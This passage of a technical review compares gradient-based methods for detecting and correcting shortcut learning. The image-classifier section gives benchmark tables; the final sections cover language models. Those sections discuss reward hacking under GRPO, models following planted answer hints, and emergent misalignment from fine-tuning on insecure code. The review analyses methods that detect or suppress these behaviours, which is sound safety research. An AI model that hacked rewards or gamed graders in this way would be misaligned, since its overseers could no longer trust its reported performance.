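
where $d$ is the step size and $w$ the last layer's weights for each class. Every false negative therefore moves in the same direction. The score depends on which concepts the last layer favours and which ones were missing from the image to begin with.

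To test the flagged concepts, the researchers removed them from the activations when classifying new images:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |

The Waterbirds threshold came from comparing concepts with the known backgrounds. The CelebA experiment reused the same settings, so it is the stricter test. The flagged CelebA concepts correlated only weakly with gender and often seemed to capture hair length or shape. On Colored MNIST, removing concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out images, probably because the colour concepts also contained information about shape.

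### Labels, data and cost

| Method | Group labels needed | Other data needed | Gradients stored | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraSP | None | Validation set, without group labels | One per training sample | Distances between all pairs in a class |
| Common Gradient Descent | All training samples | Validation set, preferably with groups | None between steps | One gradient per group at each step |
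| GERNE, known groups | All training samples | Validation set, preferably with groups | None between steps | Two batches at each step |
| GERNE, unknown groups | None in training | Validation set, preferably with groups | None between steps | A biased network, then two batches at each step |
| Concept probe | None | Held-out images with class labels and enough mistakes | None | One backward pass per mistake, no retraining |

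GraSP's pairwise distances take up a lot of memory on large datasets. The 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds form about 6.8 million pairs, but the 138,503 CelebA images of people who are not blond form 9.6 billion, which would take roughly 38 gigabytes at four bytes per distance. The concept probe needs far fewer computing resources and works on models that can't be retrained, but its 63.8% on Waterbirds is far below the 92.9% of Deep Feature Reweighting, which needs group labels and used a larger network.

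Gradients do not always justify the extra computation. Kumar's blur test needs only two forward passes per training image, and rebalancing with its flags raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23.5 points, compared with 7.7 for GraSP. The two results are not directly comparable, because Zeng and colleagues tested GraSP by training only a logistic regression on fixed features.

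## How much does gradient alignment help, and when does it fail?

Zhao and colleagues compared gradient alignment with competing methods by training every method themselves, using the same network and schedule for all methods on a given dataset. They trained more than 700 models. They used a small fully connected network for Colored MNIST, a 20-layer ResNet for Corrupted CIFAR10, and an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet for Waterbirds and CelebA.

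The table gives unbiased accuracy at the best epoch, averaged over three runs. The two biased networks estimate the "mined" groups without bias labels.

| Method | Groups | Colored MNIST, 98% | Corrupted CIFAR10, first set, 99.5% | Corrupted CIFAR10, second set, 99% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 73.6 | 17.9 | 20.6 | 77.1 | 77.4 |
| Learning from Failure | – | 86.7 | 34.6 | 42.2 | 80.4 | 84.4 |
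| Product of experts | – | 75.4 | 42.7 | 36.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
| Static reweighting | Mined | 88.6 | 33.4 | 47.4 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Gradient alignment | Mined | 89.5 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 86.1 | 89.5 |
| Static reweighting | True | 87.9 | 33.4 | 46.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Gradient alignment | True | 89.1 | 33.9 | 51.1 | 87.9 | 92.3 |

Gradient alignment is usually the best method that doesn't use bias labels, but product of experts sometimes beats it. Product of experts combines a biased network's predictions with those of the new network during training, much as Fazla and Hashemi do in their second stage. It scored higher than gradient alignment on the first Corrupted CIFAR10 set at ρ = 99% (45.6% against 42.6%) and on the second at ρ = 99.5% (42.4% against 41.8%).

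Gradient alignment did no better on the first Corrupted CIFAR10 set at 99.5% when it used the true groups, so poor mining does not explain the large loss there. Product of experts is erratic, though. It scored 80.2% on Colored MNIST at ρ = 95%, below ERM's 85.7%, and its accuracy on the second Corrupted CIFAR10 set rose from 36.8% to 42.4% when the number of conflicting images halved.

### Best epoch or last epoch?

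Someone correcting an unknown shortcut has no unbiased test data for picking the best epoch, and anyone who had such data could also use it for training, for example to refit the last layer. Zhao and colleagues themselves call some of the best-epoch scores "excessively optimistic". They therefore also report the last epoch, which they fixed in advance:

| Method | Groups | Colored MNIST, 98% | Corrupted CIFAR10, first set, 99.5% | Corrupted CIFAR10, second set, 99% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 99% |
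|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 73.5 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |
| Learning from Failure | – | 75.1 | 32.1 | 40.5 | 76.9 | 61.0 |
| Product of experts | – | 75.0 | 39.4 | 35.7 | 83.2 | 74.5 |
| Static reweighting | Mined | 79.6 | 29.4 | 39.5 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Gradient alignment | Mined | 88.9 | 34.3 | 49.3 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Static reweighting | True | 79.2 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
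| Gradient alignment | True | 88.6 | 32.8 | 50.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

On CelebA, Learning from Failure drops by 23.4 points between the two tables. Mined groups drop by 7.8 points with static weights and by 2.1 points with gradient alignment. The result with static weights also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

The selection rule can also matter a lot for other methods. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) debiases a trained network by removing neurons. On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 80.4% when they chose the pruned network with validation data and 67.9% when they took the last pruned network.

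Selecting models by accuracy on conflicting images alone can favour one that reverses the shortcut. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared two selection rules on photographs of dogs and cats in which fur colour always matched the species. When selected using held-out training images, a method called SelecMix scored 32.4% on conflicting test images and 72.3% on aligned ones. When selected using conflicting test images, it scored 81.0% on conflicting images and 29.0% on aligned ones. Zhao and colleagues select by overall unbiased accuracy, which is less prone to this problem.

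Last-epoch scores are stronger evidence, but they depend on the length of training. Static reweighting peaks early, so it would have scored better with a shorter schedule. The last-epoch scores also still include any advantage from setting γ and the mining threshold η separately for different datasets.

### Better groups or better weights?

Giving both weighting methods the true groups isolates the effect of the weights. Across the 14 combinations of dataset and ρ, gradient alignment beat static reweighting by 0.5 to 4.2 points at the best epoch and by 3.2 to 25.9 points at the last. The largest gap was on Colored MNIST at ρ = 99.5%, where gradient alignment scored 77.7% at the last epoch and static reweighting scored 51.8%.

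Results are similar on the second Corrupted CIFAR10 set at ρ = 99% with mined groups. At the best epoch, static reweighting accounts for 26.8 points of the gain over ERM and gradient alignment adds 2.6. At the last epoch, the figures are 21.0 and 9.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding the conflicting images and giving them more weight, while gradient alignment mainly helps the improvement last to the end of training.

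Better mining would help most on the natural photographs. In the last-epoch table, replacing mined groups with true ones adds 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 4.4 on CelebA, where mining misses half the conflicting images. On Colored MNIST and the first Corrupted CIFAR10 set, the mined groups did slightly better than the true ones, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

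Outside evidence is limited. *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (2024) includes gradient alignment with mined groups among its baselines on Corrupted CIFAR10:

| ρ | ERM | Learning from Failure | Gradient alignment | Marginal Debiased Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 23.1 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| 99% | 25.8 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| 98% | 30.1 | 39.9 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| 95% | 39.4 | 50.3 | 55.1 | 57.8 |

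The Marginal Debiased Network uses a balanced set with bias labels to learn how strictly to separate the classes, so gradient alignment came close to it with less information. Gradient alignment beat Learning from Failure by 2.3 to 4.8 points. These scores come from the epoch with the best unbiased validation accuracy, so they do not test whether gradient alignment is stable late in training. The scores for Learning from Failure also match those in De Moura Matos and colleagues to within rounding, which suggests that the scores in both papers come from an earlier one.

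### Thirty conflicting images, or none

Zhao and colleagues also reduced the number of conflicting images in Colored MNIST far below the usual level, apparently using the true groups:

| Conflicting images | ρ | ERM | Static reweighting | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 99.7% | 32.8 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| 60 | 99.9% | 18.3 | 27.3 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 99.95% | 14.1 | 22.9 | 53.9 |

When the number of images fell from 180 to 30, or about three per digit, gradient alignment lost 14 points and static reweighting lost 33. The experiment does not show whether mining could find so few images.

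Gradient alignment cannot work when the training data contains no conflicting images, because every batch then lacks them. For this case, Zhao and colleagues suggest methods that directly discourage reliance on easy features, such as spectral decoupling. In their comparison, however, spectral decoupling never outperformed ERM by more than one point at the best epoch.

Seo and colleagues instead create the missing images that conflict with the shortcut. A vision-language model lists keywords for each training image, such as "woman" or "glasses". For each class, their method, BiasEdit, keeps the keywords that make the class more likely and picks the one that carries the most information about the label. An image-editing model then creates the conflicting images by changing either the shortcut or the class. For example, it turns a young woman into a young man or an old woman. The researchers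 train an ordinary ERM network on both the original and edited images.

They tested this on training sets with no conflicting images and used held-out images from the same biased data to choose the epoch. Each cell gives accuracy on conflicting test images, then on aligned ones.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.6 / 100.0 | 1.1 / 100.0 | 91.3 / 96.6 |
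| BFFHQ faces | 38.0 / 99.3 | 39.5 / 97.9 | 62.5 / 98.9 |
| Dogs and cats | 20.0 / 97.3 | 30.4 / 83.5 | 59.0 / 96.9 |
| Waterbirds | 21.7 / 95.1 | 39.9 / 83.5 | 58.3 / 91.5 |

A random sample of the combined images, cut to the size of the original training set, did almost as well on Colored MNIST as the full combined set (92.7% against 94.0%, averaged over the two groups), so the gain does not come simply from having more data. The extra information comes from the pretrained models, which learned elsewhere that colour and shape can vary separately, and from the class names, which identify the attribute to predict. Accuracy on conflicting images is still only moderately above chance on the three photographic datasets, which have two classes each. The edited images could also serve as the conflicting group for gradient alignment, but Seo and colleagues did not try this.

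### Two shortcuts at once

Multi-Color MNIST gives each digit two background colours. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. Zhao and colleagues ran gradient alignment with mined groups and took the results for other methods from an earlier paper. De Moura Matos and colleagues later added results for ERM, VCBA, and their own pruned network with further training.

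| Method | Both colours aligned | Only right conflicts | Only left conflicts | Both conflict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0 | 97.2 | 30.3 | 5.2 | 58.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 52.0 |
| DebiAN | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 72.0 |
| Gradient alignment, mined groups | 100.0 | 89.7 | 96.1 | 24.3 | 77.5 |
| VCBA | 100.0 | 90.9 | 77.5 | 24.1 | 73.1 |
| Pruned network, trained further | 100.0 | 97.5 | 71.1 | 13.7 | 70.6 |

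ERM relies mainly on the left colour. Learning from Failure corrects that but switches to the right colour, so its average accuracy is lower than ERM's. Gradient alignment avoids the switch and has the best average accuracy, but it misclassifies three quarters of the images in which both colours conflict. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method can manage several biases, which is a stronger claim than that error rate supports.

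The way the groups form probably explains part of the failure. The biased networks are likely to learn the left colour, the more reliable cue, so most images in the mined conflicting group have the wrong left colour. If the two colours vary independently, about 95% of those images still have the expected right colour. Balancing the groups then makes the left colour much less useful but leaves the right one almost as useful as before. Images that conflict with both colours are also very rare, and only about 30 would be expected in a training set of 60,000.

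### Equal error rates

Two fairness measures compare a model's predictions across values of the shortcut. For CelebA, demographic parity is

$$1 - \big|P(\text{predicted blond} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{predicted blond} \mid \text{woman})\big|$$

Equalised odds makes the same comparison separately for blond and non-blond people, then averages the two results. Both measures equal 1 when there is no difference.

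| Method | Waterbirds, parity | Waterbirds, odds | CelebA, parity | CelebA, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Learning from Failure | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Static reweighting, mined groups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gradient alignment, mined groups | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

On Waterbirds, gradient alignment almost removes the effect of the background. The model still makes mistakes, but about equally often on land and water backgrounds.

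Learning from Failure has the higher demographic parity on CelebA, but that measure is a poor guide when hair colour really differs between the groups. In the standard training set, about 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so a perfect classifier would score only 0.78 on data with those proportions. Equalised odds does not have this problem, and gradient alignment scores best on it.

### Adding a self-supervised task

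Zhao and colleagues also make more use of the many aligned images by adding a self-supervised task, which needs no extra labels. For Corrupted CIFAR10, the network also learns to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. For Waterbirds, it learns to produce similar features for matching regions in two crops of the same photograph.

| Dataset, last epoch | ERM | ERM with extra task | Gradient alignment, mined groups | Gradient alignment with extra task |
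|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set, 95% | 42.6 | 51.8 | 59.6 | 63.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set, 99.5% | 15.6 | 23.7 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, second set, 99.5% | 14.2 | 20.2 | 40.5 | 48.6 |
| Waterbirds, 95% | 75.7 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 86.9 |

The gain on the first set at 99.5% is 10.2 points, and it rises to 12.8 points with the true groups (from 32.8% to 45.6%). That suggests a lack of useful features was limiting accuracy there, not the choice of groups. A plausible reason is that the shape of a car is much more useful than fog or low contrast for working out which way up a picture is. The smaller gain on Waterbirds fits this explanation, because that network was pretrained on ImageNet and already had useful features. The extra task slows training but does not slow the finished classifier.

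### Choosing settings without group labels

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) measures how much worst-group accuracy a method loses when researchers choose its settings without group labels. This measure, the Price of Unawareness, is the best worst-group accuracy among all candidate settings divided by the worst-group accuracy of the candidate with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. A value of 1 means the labels were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues' results imply a value of about 2 for Just Train Twice on CelebA.

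Ordinary validation data mislead for two reasons. They usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a biased model scores well on them. A network that is unlearning a shortcut may also get worse on aligned images for several epochs before it recovers. Average validation accuracy then dips, and stopping training at the first decline misses the better model. In tests of Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and MaskTune on Waterbirds, the settings with the highest validation accuracy produced models about as biased as those trained with ERM, or more biased.

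Gradient alignment partly answers this criticism, because it does not need early stopping and is not very sensitive to its settings, at least on Colored MNIST. Answering it fully would require choosing η and γ using only biased validation data.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues remove the settings in their method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB). TAB trains a helper network and records each sample's loss at every epoch. It then splits each class into two clusters by loss history, repeats samples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new network. They report that TAB achieves better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that use no group labels. Zhao and colleagues also use the whole training history, but average it into one score and apply a cutoff. TAB balances the number of samples rather than their gradients, so memorisation could weaken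 its effect late in training, as it does with static reweighting.

Another response is AUTO-D3M, from *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024), which selects training data by estimating which examples contribute to the bias. It uses no group labels for training or for choosing settings, and its worst-group accuracy is competitive with that of methods that do. However, for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut, the researchers manually inspected the candidate patterns and picked the one that captured negation.

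### Weak shortcuts and unbiased data

A practitioner may not know whether the data contain a shortcut. On a version of Colored MNIST with no shortcut, where colour was unrelated to the digit, gradient alignment with mined groups scored 96.8%, compared with 97.8% for ERM and 95.1% for Learning from Failure. Without a shortcut to find, the mining step tends to pick out difficult images, which the second stage then emphasises. The one-point loss relative to ERM is small, but this result comes from a single easy dataset.

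Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, found much larger losses for related methods. They argue that the standard benchmarks differ from natural data in the magnitude and prevalence of their bias. Magnitude is how far the mix of labels among samples with a given cue departs from the overall mix. Prevalence is the share of samples that contain any cue whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. Every image in Colored MNIST contains such a cue, its colour, so the prevalence is 100%. At a threshold of 0.1, they measured a prevalence of 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 15% for race in the COMPAS criminal-justice records.

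They then built versions of Colored MNIST with these properties. The last column shows Learning from Failure with their proposed change, Debias in Destruction, which trains the biased network on images with shuffled patches so that it cannot learn shape.

| Training data | ERM | Learning from Failure | With shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
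| High magnitude, low prevalence | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |

Learning from Failure helps only in the last row, which resembles the usual benchmark. In the low-prevalence rows, most images are neutral, with no informative cue. The biased network learns the digits from these images, so its loss on them is low and the debiased network gives them little weight, although they are the best examples of the task.

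Kuang and colleagues cite gradient alignment as part of this family but did not test it. Its mining step could cause the same problem. Suppose 800 of 10,000 images contain a cue that is right 98% of the time. Then 16 images conflict with the cue and 9,200 are neutral. If the biased networks learn the neutral images easily, the mining step places them in the aligned group. At the start of training with γ = 1, gradient alignment would then give the 16 conflicting images as much total weight as the other 9,984. Neutral images that the biased networks do not learn easily would be placed in the conflicting group, which would reduce the effect.

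The criticism has limits. In the low-magnitude row, the shortcut does little harm, so there is little to correct. Methods of this kind also help on some natural data. In the same paper, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 45.6% to 73.1%, but lowered it on MultiNLI from 76.4% to 73.0%. Shuffling patches nearly restores ERM's average accuracy and, where the shortcut is strong but rare, raises accuracy on conflicting images from 85.2% with ERM to 90.6%. The method requires knowing that the task depends on shape, which is usually easier than knowing what the shortcut is.

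Gradient alignment can help even without the most extreme correlations. At ρ = 95%, Zhao and colleagues found that using it with mined groups raised best-epoch accuracy from 85.7% to 92.1% on Colored MNIST and from 44.9% to 61.0% on the first Corrupted CIFAR10 set. But every image in both datasets still contains an informative cue, so these results do not resolve the objection about prevalence.

### Pretrained networks

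Gradient alignment clearly helped the largest networks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which were 18-layer ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, but these are small. A large pretrained model may need only a new last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues' networks did. Gradient alignment could set the weights for that layer alone, but Zhao and colleagues applied it only while training whole networks.

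## Do these gradient signals work in language models?

In 2026, several research groups used gradients to find or correct shortcuts in language models. Their methods rely mainly on the gradient's direction. In the one direct comparison, the gradient's size did not separate shortcut responses from honest ones. Most of the experiments used small models or shortcuts that the researchers had planted.

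### From one label to many tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token is a classification over the whole vocabulary with its own cross-entropy loss, so the gradient contribution of a whole response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\sum_t (2 - 2p_t)$$

This total depends heavily on length. A 200-token solution with p = 0.9 at each token contributes 40, while a single-token answer contributes at most 2, however wrong it is.

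The groups are also harder to define. A digit's colour is visible in the image, but a correct solution to a maths problem may come from reasoning, memory or a hint in the question, and the dataset rarely records which.

In reinforcement learning, there may be no correct text to imitate. The model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A shortcut here is any way of getting a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

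GRPO, a common algorithm, multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the six each have an advantage of 0.58, whether they solved the task honestly or hacked the reward, and the other two each have −1.73.

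If every response to a problem earns the reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no gradient for that problem. This resembles gradient starvation, because once a hack always works, the reward no longer pushes the model to learn the task. Problems without a gradient are common even without hacks. In the first round of an experiment with arithmetic puzzles, *LESSER* (2026) found a nonzero advantage in only 1,835 of 5,120 problems.

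A shortcut can also spread when the reward does not favour it directly. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) rewarded a small model only for correct arithmetic but added a suggested answer to each question. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation.

### Scoring samples against clean data

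Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training, which Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in March 2026 in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, scores each training sample by two properties of its gradient. The first, $A$, is the cosine similarity between the sample's gradient and the average gradient on a validation set that the shortcut does not solve. The second, $R$, is the share of the gradient norm that comes from the tokens of the final answer rather than from the reasoning before it. The score and the resulting weight are

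$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

with the thresholds and strengths that they chose. A sample with $A$ = −0.1 and $R$ = 0.8 has a score of 0.7 and a weight of 0.12. A sample with $A$ = 0.3 or more and $R$ = 0.5 or less keeps its full weight.

The method also changes the gradients. It halves the answer-token part when $R$ is above 0.5 and applies a projection when $A$ is below 0.3.

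The test model had 3.2 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of a small modern language model. It learned three synthetic tasks. In one, it had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. "Accuracy" is the score on test samples where the shortcut gives the right answer, and "robustness" is the score where it gives the wrong one.

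| Method | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Removing high-confidence samples | 74.7 | 54.6 |
| Removing samples by estimated influence | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| Reweighting only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Gradient changes only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| Full method | 92.5 | 87.9 |

The validation data probably explain much of this gain. Labels follow the shortcut rule in 70% of the training samples and the true rule in 30%, so where the two rules disagree, most training labels are apparently wrong. This setup is closer to label noise than to Colored MNIST, where every label is correct. Nothing in the training set indicates which rule to prefer, but all 500 validation samples follow the true rule. Cao and colleagues do not report results for a model trained directly on those 500 samples, which would show how much the gradient method adds.

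The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the paper's table of settings, the same configuration scores 87.6% on accuracy and 74.2% on robustness, well below the main result. The score is also not especially good at detecting shortcut samples, as the full method's F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for removing high-confidence samples. If the 70% of samples that follow the shortcut rule count as shortcut samples, flagging the entire training set would give an F1 of 0.82.

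### A projection that can remove the useful part

The projection subtracts the part of a sample's gradient $g_s$ that lies along the validation gradient $g_V$:

$$g_s' = g_s - \frac{g_s^\top g_V}{\|g_V\|^2}\, g_V$$

Whether this helps depends on the sign of the cosine similarity. A small training step of size η along $-g_s$ changes the validation loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_s^\top g_V$$

The method projects every sample with a similarity below 0.3. This removes the harmful part of steps with negative similarity, which raise the validation loss, but it also removes the helpful part of steps with similarity between 0 and 0.3, which lower the loss.

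For example, suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0). A sample with gradient (0.2, 0.98) helps on the validation data and one with gradient (−0.2, 0.98) hurts, but after projection both become (0, 0.98). Projecting only samples whose similarity to the validation gradient is negative would leave the helpful sample's gradient unchanged.

The mistake could affect many samples. Cao and colleagues report that the similarities of non-shortcut samples cluster symmetrically around zero, so about half of these similarities should be slightly positive. They also treat an average similarity close to zero as good, although zero means the training gradient has no first-order effect on the validation loss. The average similarity was −0.08 with ordinary training, −0.14 with the gradient changes alone and −0.03 with the full method. The formula therefore does not explain why robustness rose so much, and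 the released code may differ from it.

### Do shortcut samples have strong gradients?

Cao and colleagues say shortcut samples generate strong gradients that reduce the training loss efficiently. In image classifiers, by contrast, bias-aligned samples have very small gradients once the network has learned the shortcut.

The difference is partly due to timing. The aligned group's total gradient contribution can be strong early in training, when its samples outnumber the others, but a single aligned sample's contribution is not strong late in training.

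The synthetic tasks should show a weaker form of the same pattern. If the two rules disagree on 100 training samples and 70 of the labels follow the shortcut, a model that uses only the shortcut does best with p = 0.7 on those 70 samples and p = 0.3 on the other 30. Each of the 70 then contributes 0.6, and each of the 30 contributes 1.4.

The experiments do not test the claim about strength, because neither part of the score depends on the total length of a sample's gradient. Cosine similarity divides the length out, and the answer-token share is a ratio.

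That share could also behave differently in a model that writes long solutions. If we use gradient contributions as a rough substitute for parameter-gradient norms, 50 reasoning tokens at p = 0.8 contribute 20 in total. An answer token at p = 0.5 adds 1, or about 5% of the new total. Once the model has learned a shortcut and gives the answer token p = 0.99, the share drops to 0.1%. The share would therefore stay far below the 50% threshold and would fall as the model came to rely on the shortcut.

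### Removing the strongest direction of a fine-tune

Shortcuts are more likely to produce large gradients during fine-tuning, because the model has already learned much of the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a method called GRASP, which is unrelated to the 2022 clustering method GraSP.

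One of their examples is a set of programs generated from instructions that asked for deliberately hidden security flaws, so the data may teach a malicious persona as well as a way of coding. Models fine-tuned on this set also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that the effect did not appear when the same kind of insecure code was framed as educational.

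Every example in the set has the persona, so ρ is effectively 100%, and gradient alignment would have no conflicting group to emphasise. GRASP instead looks for one direction that the examples share:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen network.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest direction of change. This is the top pair of singular vectors, $u$ and $v$, of the total update.
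3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model.
4. At every step, subtract the part of the gradient $G$ that lies along this direction:

$$G' = G - (u^\top G\, v)\, u v^\top$$

This projection removes a direction that is supposed to be harmful, whereas Cao and colleagues' formula removes one that is supposed to be helpful. The original model keeps whatever it had already learned along that direction.

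The theory assumes that the persona pushes all examples the same way, that the task spreads its push over many directions, and that the persona's push is much stronger. The persona supposedly surprises the original model more than the task does. Let $a$ be the average strength of the persona's gradient, $m$ the size of the average task gradient and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. Ignoring sampling noise, the match between the recovered direction and the persona's true direction is at least

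$$1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}}$$

The match is at least 0.9 when $a$ is five times $m$ and $r = 16$. When $a$ equals $m$ and $r = 4$, the lower bound on the match is 0, which guarantees nothing.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Effect, ordinary | Effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32-billion-parameter model | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
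| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial advice, 1.5 billion | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. With those included, the misalignment rate was 59.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code and still 0% for GRASP. GRASP scored 86.2% on the task after two epochs and needed a third to reach its reported score, while ordinary fine-tuning needed about two. On the financial data, GRASP beat ordinary fine-tuning, but both made the advice worse than the original model's, which scored 1.69 for content.

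The projection itself works as intended. In the medical model, the average share of the weight update along the removed direction fell from 0.72 to 0.015, even though the optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients after the projection.

It is less certain that the strongest direction is always the spurious one. In the two smaller models, it accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance in the update on average, but a dominant direction could equally belong to the task. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the top direction of the weight update in reinforcement learning recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, so removing that direction could remove what the model was meant to learn.

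This does not contradict Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' theorem, because its assumptions exclude such a case. But someone using GRASP on a new dataset cannot automatically tell the two cases apart. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction before removing it. Their main comparisons also lack a control that removes a random direction or the second-strongest one.

### Gradient fingerprints for reward hacking

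In April 2026, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) published the most direct comparison of gradient size and direction in language models, *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. It tries to recognise responses that earn the reward dishonestly but contain plausible reasoning. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most.
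2. Attach LoRA matrices to those layers and compute the gradient of the response's loss with respect to them.
3. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving angles.
4. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means.
6. Have a strong language model judge the 16 responses nearest each cluster's centre, and label the cluster with more honest responses "non-hacking".

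The method then scores each response from its distances to the two centres. Step 4 discards the gradient's size, so the method uses only its direction.

Wang and colleagues tested three settings. In maths and programming, the question contained a disguised hint, such as the correct answer. They counted a response as a hack if it was correct with the true hint but wrong with a false one. The third setting used multiple-choice logic problems, where a model can guess correctly after faulty reasoning. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

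On the logic problems, the fingerprints had an F1 score of about 80%. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give an accepted answer, scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 40%. On programming, the fingerprints scored about 80%, TRACE about 60%, and the language model about 10%.

The maths F1 scores are harder to interpret. They were 0.77 and 0.76 at training steps 5 and 10, but fell to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it does not suit such an unequal mix. F1 here also seems to measure how well the method finds honest responses, because a random even split would then score about 0.14, close to the reported 0.16.

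If so, the earlier scores are less impressive than they look. In the samples that the appendix describes, 71% of responses were honest at step 5 and 82% at step 10, so a detector that called every response honest would score 0.83 at step 5 and 0.90 at step 10. The detection set may have had a different proportion of honest responses.

### Why the norm did not separate the responses

The appendix also compares the gradient norms of the two kinds of response, with standard deviations:

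| Task and training step | Hacking | Non-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 0.33 ± 0.45 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
| Logic, step 10 | 0.36 ± 0.42 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| Maths, step 5 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.12 |
| Maths, step 10 | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |

The ranges overlap almost completely. In maths, hacks had slightly smaller gradients on average at step 5 and slightly larger ones at step 10.

A likely reason is that the model wrote these responses itself. In an image classifier, the label comes from outside and can contradict the prediction, which gives a green zero its large gradient. A language model instead draws each token from its own probabilities, so the token's expected gradient contribution is

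$$\sum_k p_k (2 - 2p_k) = 2 - 2\sum_k p_k^2$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This measures how uncertain the model is, whether it is solving the problem or copying a hint.

Gradient direction contains useful information, though some of it is available without gradients. On maths, the gradient fingerprints scored 0.77, 0.76 and 0.67 at steps 5, 10 and 15. These scores are 0.06 to 0.12 higher than those from clustering the internal representations of the same layers, which were 0.65, 0.66 and 0.61. Clusters of ordinary text embeddings scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

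### Filtering out the hacks

Wang and colleagues then used the fingerprints to correct a model. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses from that checkpoint, kept the ones with correct answers and removed suspected hacks. They fine-tuned the model on the rest. True accuracy counts only responses that pass the false-hint test:

| Training | BigMath | Programming |
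|---|---|---|
| Clean data throughout | 48.4 | 36.5 |
| No intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 |
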